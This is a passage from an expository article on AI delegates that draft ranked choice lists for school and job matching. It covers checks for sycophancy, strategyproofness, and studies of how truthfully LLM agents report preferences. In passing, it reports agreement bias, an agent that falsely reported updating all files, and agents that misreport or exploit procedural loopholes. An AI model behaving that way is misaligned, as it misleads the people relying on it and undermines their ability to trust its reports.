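| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | It stops ranking carefully after line 60 |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals the applicant's exam score to someone else |

Reddit reports are a poor guide to how often people encounter each problem. Agreement bias, or deferring to the user despite opposing evidence, made up only 1.4% of the failures reported there. But when Mittal and colleagues described failures to 73 experienced users, 15 of the 17 who assessed agreement bias had encountered it.

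The users also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the 23 categories. These are impressions, some of failures people had only imagined, and most of the posts came from programming communities. Even so, the result is a reason to check for errors systematically instead of waiting for the principal to notice one. Research offers limited help so far. Mittal and colleagues identified 214 landmarks in research on these failures, such as influential papers, benchmarks and workshops, but only 20 concerned agents acting for a user.

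### Checking a list in order

A better check starts with steps that need no effort from the principal, then uses the principal's time where it helps most. No study has tested the whole procedure below, but there is evidence for several of its parts. Ordinary software, rather than the delegate, should shuffle the options, choose the pairs and count the disagreements, because a delegate may misreport what it did.

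The first check is to run the ranking again in several new sessions, with the options in a different order each time. Each session receives the facts and preferences from the conversation but not the praise, the complaints or the draft. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to give in to a challenge during conversation than when they judged the same kind of disagreement as outside evaluators. If a delegate is effectively tossing a coin to order two options, five runs will all agree only one time in 16, so they expose most guesses of this kind. If the original list differs from the new ones more than they differ from each other, something in the conversation changed it. This could be sycophancy, or a real preference that the new sessions weren't given. Reddit users have developed similar methods, comparing different chatbots and looking for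 inconsistent answers, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026).

Removing the social pressure won't remove every bias. When Zhao and colleagues had another model filter out the misleading profile information, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 49% to 67%, well below its original 87%. A delegate's filter has to be more selective, because it must remove the flattery while keeping the person's preferences.

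The next step is to compare the result with the default list. If two options are in the same order in both lists and nothing in the notes bears on that order, it probably reflects the model's leanings. The order may still be right, but it is worth asking about.

The principal then judges some pairs drawn at random from the whole list. They should not see the delegate's order, and the software should vary which option appears first. They should also be able to say that they have no preference, and the software should count those answers separately. The share of the remaining pairs on which the principal and the list disagree is an estimate of the disagreement rate for the whole list. Its margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately:

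margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the disagreement rate and *n* is the number of pairs judged. The margin is widest when *p* is 50%.

| Pairs judged | Margin if the rate is 50% | Margin if the rate is 20% | Time at 20 seconds a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 10 points | 8 points | 32 minutes |
| 24 | 20 points | 16 points | 8 minutes |

Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many pairs. A quick check of 24 pairs can reveal a very bad list. But even if the principal agrees with all 24, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 12%, or more than 700 of the 6,216 pairs in a list of 112 options, so the check can't confirm that a list is good.

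Some disagreements will come from the principal's own inconsistency. A person who gives the same answer 82% of the time when asked twice, as in the earlier example, would disagree with even a perfect list on about 10% of pairs. Repeating a few of the questions later gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from this inconsistency. Random pairs are also mostly easy to order. Two options drawn from a list of 112 are 38 places apart on average, so a low disagreement rate is weak evidence that the list puts close neighbours in the right order.

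### Where a few pairs matter most

A random sample of pairs shows how well the delegate did overall, but the principal mainly needs to get the right place. Suppose an applicant lists 112 programmes and, judging by past admission scores, will almost certainly get one of the eight on lines 21 to 28. Those eight form 28 pairs, less than half a percent of the total. A random sample of 96 pairs has about a 65% chance of including none of them, so the applicant could spend half an hour on the check without comparing any two of those eight programmes.

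Merge sort can put all eight programmes in the applicant's own order with at most 17 comparisons, fewer than in the quick random check. The answers correct errors as well as detect them, because they replace the delegate's guesses with the applicant's choices. The applicant should also look for programmes just outside the eight that belong among them, and for any they would refuse. If the forecast is uncertain, they should check a wider region of the list. They should then check pairs that changed order between runs or that seem to follow the model's default.

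Admission forecasts should only determine which pairs to check. The applicant should still order the programmes in those pairs by preference, not by the chance of getting in. The answers about these pairs shouldn't go into the estimate for the whole list, because pairs chosen for being close or doubtful will produce more disagreements than typical ones.

When the principal disagrees with the list, the delegate should ask why before correcting it. If Hana moves history above law because she dislikes memorising rules, her reason may affect other programmes too, but if she moves it because of one inspiring teacher, it may not. The delegate should add the reason to its notes and produce a new list. The software should then confirm that the corrected pairs are still in the principal's order and show which other pairs have changed order, so that the principal can see how much one remark has altered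 the list.

The principal should then judge new pairs, because the old ones only show that the delegate has learned those answers. Correcting Fell's agents on one question did not always make them right on related ones. The agents kept supporting a cheaper energy tariff for poorer households until their descriptions said explicitly that the person preferred other kinds of help. After one such correction, the agent opposed a related proposal in the later survey, but its principal was neutral.

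The last thing to check is the form. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' study found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, though it had reported updating them all. An applicant should therefore compare the approved list line by line with the one in the official system, instead of relying on the delegate's message that it has entered the list.

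## Submitting the list: what strategyproofness does and does not protect

Once the principal has checked the list, the delegate submits it. If the market's procedure is strategyproof, no one can gain by misreporting their preferences, so it is tempting to conclude that delegating is safe. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. No other list would get the principal a better place than their true preferences.
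2. The delegate knows those preferences.
3. The delegate submits what it knows.

A proof that a procedure is strategyproof shows that no other list would get a person a better result than their true list, but it doesn't show that the delegate has the true list. Ana's delegate submitted North, West, South, which wasn't her true ranking. Deferred acceptance worked as designed and gave her the best school she could get according to that list.

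The first premise can fail if the number of choices is capped, as it is on the 112-line gaokao form. It also depends on which side applies. *Truth-Telling and Information Design in School Choice Problems* (Sun and He, 2026) points out that students do best by reporting their true preferences when they apply to colleges, but can gain by misreporting when the colleges make the offers. Both versions are called deferred acceptance, so a delegate has to read the rules of the particular market.

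### How other people's lists fix the menu

*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) gives a simple way to work out Ana's menu, the schools still open to her, under deferred acceptance. The schools make offers to every student except Ana, in order of priority, and each student keeps the best offer so far. Ana's menu is then every school that has an empty seat or gives her priority over the student it ended up with.

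In the example from the first section, North offers its seat to Ben, who keeps it. South and West both make offers to Chloe, who keeps South. West then offers its seat to Ben, who prefers North, so West's seat stays empty. Ana's menu is South, where she has higher priority than Chloe, and West, where the seat is empty. North is not on her menu because Ben has higher priority there.

This calculation never uses Ana's own list, so she can't change the menu by misreporting, and she gets her favourite option on the menu by submitting an honest list. Her delegate therefore doesn't have to forecast where other students will apply, which is an advantage of strategyproof procedures.

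### What an unsure delegate should submit

A delegate is rarely certain of its principal's preferences. Suppose Ana's delegate knows that North is her favourite but not whether she cares more about laboratories or the journey. It estimates how much she would value each school in either case.

| | Chance | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories matter more | 40% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
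| The journey matters more | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Expected utility | | 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Ana's most likely order is North, West, South, but the delegate should submit North, South, West. She loses 0.1 if the delegate wrongly ranks South above West, compared with 0.7 if it wrongly ranks West above South.

The same rule works for longer lists. Ana always gets the school on her menu that comes highest on the submitted list. If the delegate sorts all the schools by expected utility, she gets the school with the highest expected utility on whatever menu she faces, so the delegate doesn't need to know the menu.

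The rule requires the delegate to estimate how strongly Ana would feel in each case, and the experiments described earlier didn't establish that models can do this reliably. The rule also doesn't replace asking Ana which factor matters more to her. When her menu is South and West, the delegate's list is worth 0.72 to her on average, and her answer would raise that average to 0.78.

People who write their own lists face similar uncertainty. Lee (2026) argues in *Preference Learning in School Choice Problems* that what economists call students' preferences are better understood as expectations, because families have no firsthand experience of most schools.

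### When an open place is bad news

Ranking by expected utility can go wrong when the menu carries information about what Ana would like. Suppose West is worth 0.5 to her, and a new school, East, is equally likely to be excellent, worth 1, or poor, worth 0.2. East's expected utility is 0.6, so the rule ranks it above West. But other families know which kind of school East is, and their children have priority there. If East is excellent, they fill it, so Ana can get in only if it is poor and worth less to her than West.

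If East and West are the only schools Ana might get and her delegate ranks East above West, she gets West when East is excellent and East when East is poor, for an average value of 0.35. If the delegate ranks West first, she always gets West, which is worth 0.5. The delegate should have considered how good East would be if it still had a seat for Ana, not how good it is on average.

Kloosterman and Troyan (2020), in *School choice with asymmetric information*, describe a "curse of acceptance" that arises when some students know more than others about how good the schools are. Deferred acceptance is then no longer strategyproof, and the less informed students may be worse off than with no school choice at all. Working out their best list can be very complex. Students who know their own preferences should still report them honestly.

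Kloosterman and Troyan propose giving every student a secure school, one where their priority guarantees a seat if they list it first. South is secure for Ana because she has top priority there. In their model, uninformed students can protect themselves by listing their secure school first. A delegate might also reduce the problem by looking up what better-informed families already know, such as inspection results or staff turnover.

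### Less reason to find out

Strategyproofness may even make the second premise less likely to hold. In Lee's model, students choose between a school that is better on average and an ordinary one, with a third school as everyone's last choice. Under deferred acceptance they can put the better school first without risk, so many do. That lowers each applicant's chance of getting in, so they have less reason to find out whether the school would suit them. Their lists become more alike, and more seats go to students who hardly prefer the school they get. *Assignment mechanisms* (2021) also finds, in a simplified model, that too few applicants learn about their own tastes under a strategyproof procedure.

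Lee finds that the loss grows as information becomes harder to get, so a delegate that can compare schools easily could help, but only if it also learns what the family wants. Strategyproofness makes it safe for a family to submit its true preferences, and the family may take that as a reason to spend less time working out what those preferences are.

### People misreport even when honesty is best

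Many people violate the third premise when they submit lists themselves. Hoshino and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which 30% to 70% of people reported their true preferences under deferred acceptance. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites evidence that some applicants in the American residency match also submitted rankings that didn't fit their preferences, despite the high stakes.

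Some people don't understand or trust the procedure. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2021), in *School Choice and Loss Aversion*, offer another explanation, that people dislike losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Someone who expects a rejection from a popular school might move it down the list to avoid getting their hopes up.

People can pass these habits on to a delegate in conversation. If Ana thinks she has no chance at North, she may say that she wants South. A delegate that takes this literally will put South first, and she will miss North if it turns out to have a place for her. The delegate should ask which school she would choose if all three offered her a place.

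### How honestly models report a known list

Hoshino and colleagues gave AI agents preferences and tested whether the agents reported them truthfully. Each market had five applicants and five places, and the agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every agent knew the other applicants' preferences and everyone's priorities, which made a profitable misreport as easy as possible to find. The researchers described the markets as job markets, high school admissions or nursery admissions, and ran each combination of conditions 100 times.

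They tested deferred acceptance, immediate acceptance, random serial dictatorship and two procedures designed to avoid a weakness of deferred acceptance, which can leave two people with places they would rather swap. Suppose Ben now prefers South to North, and North to West, while Ana still wants North most. Under deferred acceptance, Ben applies to South but loses to Chloe, who has priority there. He then takes North from Ana, who takes South from Chloe, and Chloe ends up at West. Ana and Ben would both like to swap, but the procedure doesn't allow it because Chloe has priority over Ben at South.

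Top trading cycles would let Ana and Ben swap. Each student points to their favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority. Ana points to North, North points to Ben, Ben points to South and South points to Ana. This closes a loop, so Ana gets North and Ben gets South. The procedure removes them and repeats with whoever is left. It is strategyproof because a student can't influence the loops that form without them, and an honest list gets them the best school left after those loops.

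Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance reaches the same result another way. It first runs ordinary deferred acceptance and looks for students who held a seat, caused someone else's rejection and then lost the seat. Chloe did this at South. The procedure removes South from her list and runs deferred acceptance again, which gives Ana North and Ben South, while Chloe still gets West. It isn't strategyproof, because in some markets a student can gain by misreporting.

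The table shows how often people and models submitted their true preferences.

| Procedure | Strategyproof? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | about 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 56–96% | mostly 70–90% with Gemini |

The first two rows compare people and models in the same two markets. The figures for people in the other rows come from experiments with different instructions, so those comparisons are rougher.

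The models weren't always more honest under a strategyproof procedure than under one that wasn't. Gemini reported its preferences truthfully less often under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which is not. GPT did the opposite. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents misunderstood the more complicated rules or tried to be too clever, but they could not tell which. The misreports led to worse assignments, and in some of the job markets, fewer than half of those made under top trading cycles were Pareto optimal for the applicants.

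Truth-telling was also about four percentage points lower when the researchers described a market as a job market instead of a school market, although the preferences and rules were the same. The agents sometimes named a procedure or its best strategy when the prompt hadn't, so they were probably drawing on textbook knowledge. They might do worse with a local procedure that no textbook describes.

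The paper's appendix prints the efficiency-adjusted rules in the sample prompt for ordinary deferred acceptance. This is probably an editing mistake, since the agents behaved differently under the two procedures, but it needs correcting or explaining because the main comparison depends on each prompt having the right rules.

The experiment tests only the third premise, because the agents started with the correct list. In practice the second premise is likely to be weaker. Suppose a delegate has a 75% chance of being right about the pair that decides Ana's school. If it submits the order it believes is correct 95% of the time and the reverse otherwise, it gets the pair right 72.5% of the time. Always submitting the order it believes is correct would raise that only to 75%.

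### Prompts that helped and prompts that hurt

Zhu and colleagues looked for ways to make models report more honestly. They chose four older models because these still made mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Each model played a student choosing among four schools under deferred acceptance. The prompt gave the student's preferences in order, so reporting honestly only required copying them. It also described the student's priorities and which schools most applicants seemed to favour.

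| Change to the prompt | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Explain that a rejection only moves the application to the next choice | 0.2% |
| Set out the possible outcomes step by step | 1.7% |
| Ask the model to plan for one rejection | 7.8% |
| Ask it to plan for two rejections | 5.1% |
| Ask what other students will do | 5.1% |
| Ask what other students expect it to do | 9.1% |

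A list of four schools has six pairs, so an error rate of 4.2% means about one swapped pair in every four lists. Explaining that rejections are safe almost eliminated these errors. Asking for more strategic thinking usually increased them, though the effect varied by model. Gemma's error rate rose from 2.6% to 14.3% when the prompt asked what other students expected it to do, while Gemini improved slightly.

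Zhu and colleagues suggest that planning prompts gave the models material to second-guess their preferences without helping them see that misreporting would gain them nothing. Developers should therefore tell a delegate why honesty is safe instead of asking it to think harder about its rivals. But the explanation has to be true of the market. Under immediate acceptance, a student rejected by one school can also lose a seat at the next, so telling the delegate that honesty is safe would be bad advice.

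A model's explanation of its choice is a poor way to check whether it understood. In auctions, a similar safety statement reduced the models' average bidding error from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of their 600 written plans repeated the reason in the statement. Another prompt made the models discuss worst cases much more but did not detectably improve their bids. Testers should therefore judge a delegate by the list it submits rather than by its explanation.

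Stronger models have much less to gain from such help. In auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed that amount by an average of only $0.03. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the rules to describe the price as set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to about $8.70 on items worth up to $49. It had often worked out the right strategy for a different kind of auction, in which winners pay their own bids. The two GPT models were unaffected. These results come from auctions and may not carry over to ranked lists, but they are a reason to test even a strong delegate on the exact wording it will receive.

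### Why zero recorded errors did not mean honest answers

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the full ranking with a series of questions, such as "Among the remaining schools, is South your most preferred?" A student who answers yes gets South at once. A student who truthfully answers no will eventually get something at least as good as South, provided they keep answering honestly. Students can more easily see that honesty is safe, because even the worst outcome of an honest answer is at least as good as the best outcome of a dishonest one. Such a series exists only for some sets of school priorities.

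All four models had a recorded ranking error of zero with this method, but many possible mistakes don't affect that measure. Suppose Ana prefers North but answers yes when asked whether South is her favourite. She gets South immediately, and the record contains only one school. With no pair to put in the wrong order, the software records an error of zero. Wrongly answering no can also leave the reconstructed ranking unchanged.

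Zhu and colleagues therefore checked the individual decisions. Claude made 16 errors in 194 decisions (8.2%), mostly by saying no to the student's favourite remaining school. Gemma made three in 210, Gemini made none in 179, and GPT-4o made none in 188. These rates count wrong decisions instead of wrongly ordered pairs, so they can't show whether the questions worked better than a full ranking.

### Procedures that reward misreporting

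Under immediate acceptance, the first premise is false, and a delegate trying to get its principal the best place may have to misreport their preferences. In the original example, Ana gained by putting South first, but her delegate wouldn't normally know in advance that North would reject her.

Suppose she values North at 1 and West at 0.2. She is guaranteed a seat at South if she lists it first, and she will end up at West if she lists North first and doesn't get in. Her average utility depends on her chance at North and on how much she likes South.

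| Chance at North | Value of South | North first (honest) | South first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

In all three rows, Ana prefers North to South and South to West, but the best list changes. To choose it, the delegate has to estimate her chance of admission and how strongly she prefers North. Under deferred acceptance, it would need to know only her order. Misreporting on her behalf therefore requires knowing more about her than reporting truthfully does.

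Hoshino and colleagues cite an experiment in which many people avoided honest lists under immediate acceptance but could not find the best alternative, even after repeated practice. The AI agents did better. They often misreported under immediate acceptance, and those that did usually got a place at least as good as the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, their misreports often backfired. However, these agents had access to everyone's preferences, while a real delegate would have to rely on past admissions data.

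Families used to need experience or good contacts to choose a strategic list well. A delegate can test thousands of possible lists against last year's results with little effort, so many more families could do it.

### Whether the delegate should misreport

One view is that a delegate should submit a strategic list if this gets its principal a better place. Gonczarowski and colleagues avoid the word "truthtelling" because they don't think departures from it should count as dishonesty. If the rules reward a strategic list, a delegate that insists on an honest one puts its principal at a disadvantage to families who rank strategically. In the original example, Ana has the highest priority at South, and listing it first only gets her the seat she would have had under deferred acceptance.

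Strategic lists can also convey how strongly people feel. In a version of Lee's model where students know their own preferences, an ordinary school is worth 1 to everyone and the better school is worth between 0.8 and 1.8. With equal numbers of seats at the three schools, students under deferred acceptance put the better school first if they value it above 1. Under immediate acceptance, they do so only if they value it above about 1.25, because the ordinary school may already be full if the better one rejects them. This leaves more of the better school's seats for the students who value it most. But *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare* (Troyan, 2012) shows that earlier findings in favour of immediate acceptance don't always hold once schools give some students priority.

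The opposing view is that a delegate should report what its principal wants. When Ana lists South first, Chloe falls from her first choice to her last. The district also can no longer tell from the lists which schools families really prefer. And when everyone is strategic, few people get their first choice. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) finds this in large markets with random preferences under immediate acceptance (the Boston mechanism). About 63% of students get their first choice if everyone is honest. If everyone responds strategically to their priorities, that share falls towards zero as the market grows. The assignments may still be good, since a second or third choice among thousands of schools may be nearly as good as the first.

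A more immediate reason for the principal to be cautious is that a strategic list can look just like a mistaken one. If Ana sees South ranked above North, she can't tell whether her delegate was protecting her from a bad result or had misunderstood her. The delegate should therefore draw up her true ranking first and have her check it. If it then recommends a different list, it should show her both, along with the forecast behind the change and what she would lose if the forecast were wrong.

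Ana should make the final decision, within the rules. If the form only asks for a ranking, choosing a strategic order is much like choosing a bid in an auction. If it asks her to declare that the list reflects her true preferences, a strategic order would be a false statement, and the delegate should refuse to submit it. When she hasn't given instructions, her true order is the better default, because she can recognise it as her own.

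A school district can avoid this dilemma by changing the procedure, as Boston did when it replaced immediate acceptance with deferred acceptance. Hoshino and colleagues argue that markets with AI agents may need stricter guarantees against manipulation than markets with only people, because agents are more likely to find and exploit any loophole.

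## When many delegates rank with the same few models

When a delegate's mistake gives a place to the wrong person, somebody else can't have it, so the mistake can harm people who never used the delegate. How these harms add up depends partly on whether different people's delegates make the same mistakes, which is likely if most of them run on the same few models.

### Four people and one default list

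Suppose Iris, Jonas, Kofi and Lena apply for four summer placements with one opening each, and random serial dictatorship decides who goes where.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Hospital | Museum | Theatre | Farm |
| Jonas | Museum | Hospital | Theatre | Farm |
| Kofi | Theatre | Hospital | Museum | Farm |
| Lena | Farm | Hospital | Museum | Theatre |

If the lists are faithful, all four people get their first choice, whatever order they go in. If all four delegates instead submit the model's default list (hospital, museum, theatre, farm), whoever goes first gets the hospital, the next person gets the museum, and so on. Each person has a one-in-four chance of each placement, so on average only one of the four gets their first choice, and in nine of the 24 possible orders nobody does.

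The default list is fairly close to what these people want, ordering 18 of their 24 pairs correctly (75% agreement). But when everyone submits it, the procedure has no information about who wants what, and the result is no better than assigning placements at random. Iris's chance of getting the hospital falls from 100% to 25% because the other three lists are wrong, even though the default list matches her own preferences exactly. A bigger market doesn't help. If 100 people with 100 different favourites all submitted the same list, they would still get only one first choice between them on average.

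Real delegates use what their principals tell them, so they are more likely to share some mistakes than to produce identical lists. Suppose 1,000 applicants are choosing among ten programmes with 100 places each, and each programme is the favourite of 100 people. For one applicant in ten, the delegate ranks the wrong programme first and the true favourite second. If these mistakes are spread evenly across programmes, 100 applicants still rank each programme first, and the 100 people with wrong lists miss their true favourite.

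If all the mistakes put law first, 190 people compete for its 100 places: the 100 who want law and 90 who don't. The draw admits about 53 of the first group and 47 of the second. The other 43 in the second group move to line 2 and get the programme they wanted. About 95 people miss their first choice, nearly the same number as before, but half of them now had faithful lists. Sharing a mistake about the first line therefore mainly changes who misses their first choice, with little effect on the total. The damage is much greater when delegates share the whole order, because a rejected applicant's next line is then wrong in the same way as everyone else's.

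### What theory says about shared errors

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Most of the theory is about employers or colleges that evaluate applicants, so the errors are in how applicants are ranked, whereas a delegate's errors would be in how it ranks employers or colleges for an applicant.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer. The paper proves that both firms can be right to choose the more accurate algorithm and still end up with worse hires than if both had used their own staff.

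For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each additional pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a firm's own staff and by 0.46 for the algorithm. Staff then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
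|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, their hires average 6.18, slightly below the 6.21 they would average if both relied on their own staff. The algorithm improves the first hire from 7.14 to 7.36 but lowers the second from 5.27 to 5.00, because the second firm has to take the next name on the same list instead of using an independent ranking from its own staff.

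The loss here is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, with any number of firms and sources of advice, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best possible choice of advice would give, provided no firm can gain by switching its source. The proof starts from the candidates whom firms would hire under that best choice. If earlier firms have already taken candidates worth at least half of that total, those hires alone are enough. Otherwise, candidates worth at least half are still available, and firms could have hired them by switching advice. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms' current hires must be worth at least as much.

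The guarantee holds only if each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A bias that consistently ranks good candidates below bad ones breaks this condition, and then the loss has no limit. Some of the default leanings described earlier could be such biases.

Both models resemble a market with delegates, since firms that pick candidates in random order are like applicants who pick schools under random serial dictatorship. But both models assume that a given candidate is worth the same to every firm. Under that assumption, everyone in the placement example would want the hospital most, and total value would be the same whoever got it. The loss in that example comes entirely from differences in taste, so the guarantee of half doesn't cover it.

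In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), applicants do have different tastes. The firms or colleges again make the errors, and the applicants' lists match their true preferences. When many colleges judge independently, an applicant needs only one high estimate to get in somewhere. The highest of many estimates is a good guide to ability, so with enough colleges, almost all the places go to the strongest applicants. When the colleges share one estimate, some strong applicants get in nowhere, but everyone who gets in gets their first choice, because an applicant who qualifies at one college qualifies at all of them.

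This last result depends on applicants' favourites being spread evenly across the colleges, so delegates that steer people towards the same colleges would undermine it. Peng and Garg leave errors on the applicants' side to future work. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, also model correlation in the scores that colleges give. They find that more closely correlated scores for one group generally improve results for every group, though members of that group are more likely to end up without a place. The two papers' favourable findings about shared evaluation are therefore weak evidence about shared delegates.

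### Two meetings against unlimited clones

In *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025), Liang considers a market where AI represents both sides. For example, a dating platform might have an AI "clone" of each user talk to the clones of possible partners, then match the users whose clones are most compatible. The platform can search a huge number of people, but every clone is slightly wrong. The alternative is to meet a few people chosen at random and pick the best.

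Liang describes each person by *k* attributes, such as sense of humour or attitude to religion. The person searching is at the centre of a ball with a radius of 1, and everyone else is at a random point inside it. People closer to the centre are more compatible with the searcher. Someone who meets another person learns the true distance between them. The platform can measure only the distance between their clones, and each clone has a random error in every attribute.

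The paper proves that some finite number of meetings always beats the platform, even if the platform can search an unlimited number of people. With enough meetings, a person eventually finds a very close match, while the platform's best match between clones may look good partly because of errors in the clones. Beating the platform takes 17 meetings with one attribute and fairly accurate clones (errors with a standard deviation of 0.05), but only two with enough attributes.

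The reason is that in a space with many dimensions, nearly everyone is about equally far away:

average distance to one random person = *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

reduction from meeting a second person and choosing the closer = *k* ÷ [(2*k* + 1)(*k* + 1)]

A second meeting cuts the average distance from 0.5 to 0.33 with one attribute, but only from 0.993 to 0.990 with 150. The platform's advantage over a random match shrinks even faster as attributes are added, because the closest clones increasingly belong to people whose errors happened to cancel out. When Liang simulated a platform with 10,000 candidates, two meetings became better than the platform at about 150 attributes.

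At that point the difference hardly matters to the person searching. Even 100 meetings would reduce the average distance only to about 0.966, so nobody in this model can find a much better partner than a stranger. Clones also get worse in the model as attributes are added. Because everyone has to fit inside the same ball, people differ less on each attribute, but the clone's error on each attribute stays the same. At 150 attributes, the variance of that error in the simulation is more than seven times the variance among real people. If the clones' total error stayed well below the typical distance between people, a large enough search could beat two meetings for any number of attributes.

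Liang notes that the result would also be weaker if a few attributes mattered far more than the rest, or predicted them. Research on couples suggests that compatibility isn't so simple, but many school choices may be, if a family cares mainly about distance, exam results and one or two subjects. More accurate clones would weaken the result too, because with a fixed number of attributes, the platform's best match approaches a perfect one as the clones' errors approach zero. The model also assumes that people judge compatibility perfectly once they meet, but they learn less than that from a first date or a school open day.

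In this model, the clones' errors are independent. If one AI system made every clone a little too agreeable, the distances between clones wouldn't change, so the shared error would do no harm. Uneven errors would do harm, because when the platform has more data on some people than others, it is more likely to match the searcher with someone it has more data on, even if the two groups are otherwise identical. A delegate might similarly favour universities that publish a lot about themselves.

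### Crowded inboxes

*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, the Strange Loop Canon essay, looks at what happens when everyone in a market has an agent. In its simulation, customers sought contractors for jobs ranging from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. They either messaged contractors one after another or let the platform assign one centrally.

Having a language model read customers' free-text descriptions improved matches. It also made central assignment more attractive than it was with a standard form, because the platform now had enough information to skip the back-and-forth of a search. Central assignment worked better when each message took a lot of attention, because it needed fewer messages.

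Once the market grew and every customer's agent could send messages, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Adding prices recovered most of the loss because customers could then pay to show how much they wanted a contractor.

The exact figures depend on how the simulation treats overloaded contractors. If contractors had kept sending as many replies as before, five times the requests would have cut the response rate to about 10%. A rate of 2% means they sent roughly 80% fewer replies, and the essay doesn't explain why. Real contractors would probably filter their messages or charge for quotes well before that point. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because sending a message takes an agent almost no effort, while reading it still takes the recipient's time.

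A central procedure avoids this problem. If all 12.9 million gaokao candidates submitted 112 choices each, a computer would process about 1.4 billion entries, but no student would lose anything because another student's list was long. An applicant's 90th choice affects other people only if none of the first 89 admits the applicant. Students would still compete for places even if every list were faithful, and unfaithful lists can make that competition worse.

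The distinction is less clear where people have to assess each applicant before the lists are processed. Hospitals interview residency applicants, and some New York high schools require auditions or essays, so extra applications take up staff time. They also take up staff time at American universities, most of which handle their own admissions. In a survey of more than 5,000 high school students, about half were using AI to help choose a college (Prothero, 2026, *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?*). If students' agents also make applying nearly effortless, admissions offices could face a milder version of the contractors' problem.

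### Steering students without crowding them

The best evidence on crowding in a centralized match comes from New York City's high school admissions, where students choose from more than 900 programmes. The recommendations didn't come from a language model, but crowding would arise in the same way if they had. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) wanted to tell students about strong schools nearby that were likely to admit them. The city already gives applicants an estimate of their chances at each programme, where "High" means at least 99%.

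Those estimates assume that other students behave much as before. Using data from the 2024–25 match, the researchers simulated recommending every suitable programme to every eligible student at selected middle schools. As more students took the advice, acceptance rates fell steeply, even for students whose chances had been rated "High". Students with few good schools nearby were affected most, because they all received the same few recommendations.

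The solution was to limit how many students hear about each programme. The software starts with no effective limit, simulates how students would change their lists, and runs the match. It lowers the limit for any programme that now rejects too many students with "High" chances, and repeats the process until none does. It then shares out the recommendations, giving priority to students who have none over those who already have several.

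Chiang and colleagues tested the recommendations in a randomised trial in the 2025–26 match. Of the 444 students who received them, 16.4% listed a recommended programme. Among the 822 who didn't, 10.5% listed a programme the software would have recommended to them. In the treatment group, 5.6% ended up at such a programme, compared with 3.3% in the control group, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = 0.071). No recommended programme rejected anyone in the treatment group who applied to it.

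The trial is good evidence that personalised advice changes what people list. It provides less evidence about the limits, because only about 73 treated students listed a recommended programme, probably too few to crowd anyone out even if there had been no limits. The case for the limits depends on the simulations, which assume that students who take the advice put one recommended programme at the top of their list.

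A school district can set such limits because it sends all the recommendations. Competing companies don't know what each other's delegates recommend. It would also be wrong for Ana's delegate to leave out a school she would love in order to keep it free for others. A company could still check whether its own delegates recommend the same programme to far more people than would choose it for themselves.

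### AI-drafted lists after the gaokao

China is the clearest case of a central admissions system where many applicants already draft their lists with AI. The Hunan Provincial Government cites media reports that more than 10 million people used Baidu's application assistant on 25 June 2025. AI在线's *Gaokao Volunteer Application Brings Heat to Kuaishou Deep Search* relays Quark's figure of more than 5 million reports in three days that week. These numbers count users and reports, not submitted lists, but they show that many families ask a few companies for advice at about the same time, before they know where others will apply.

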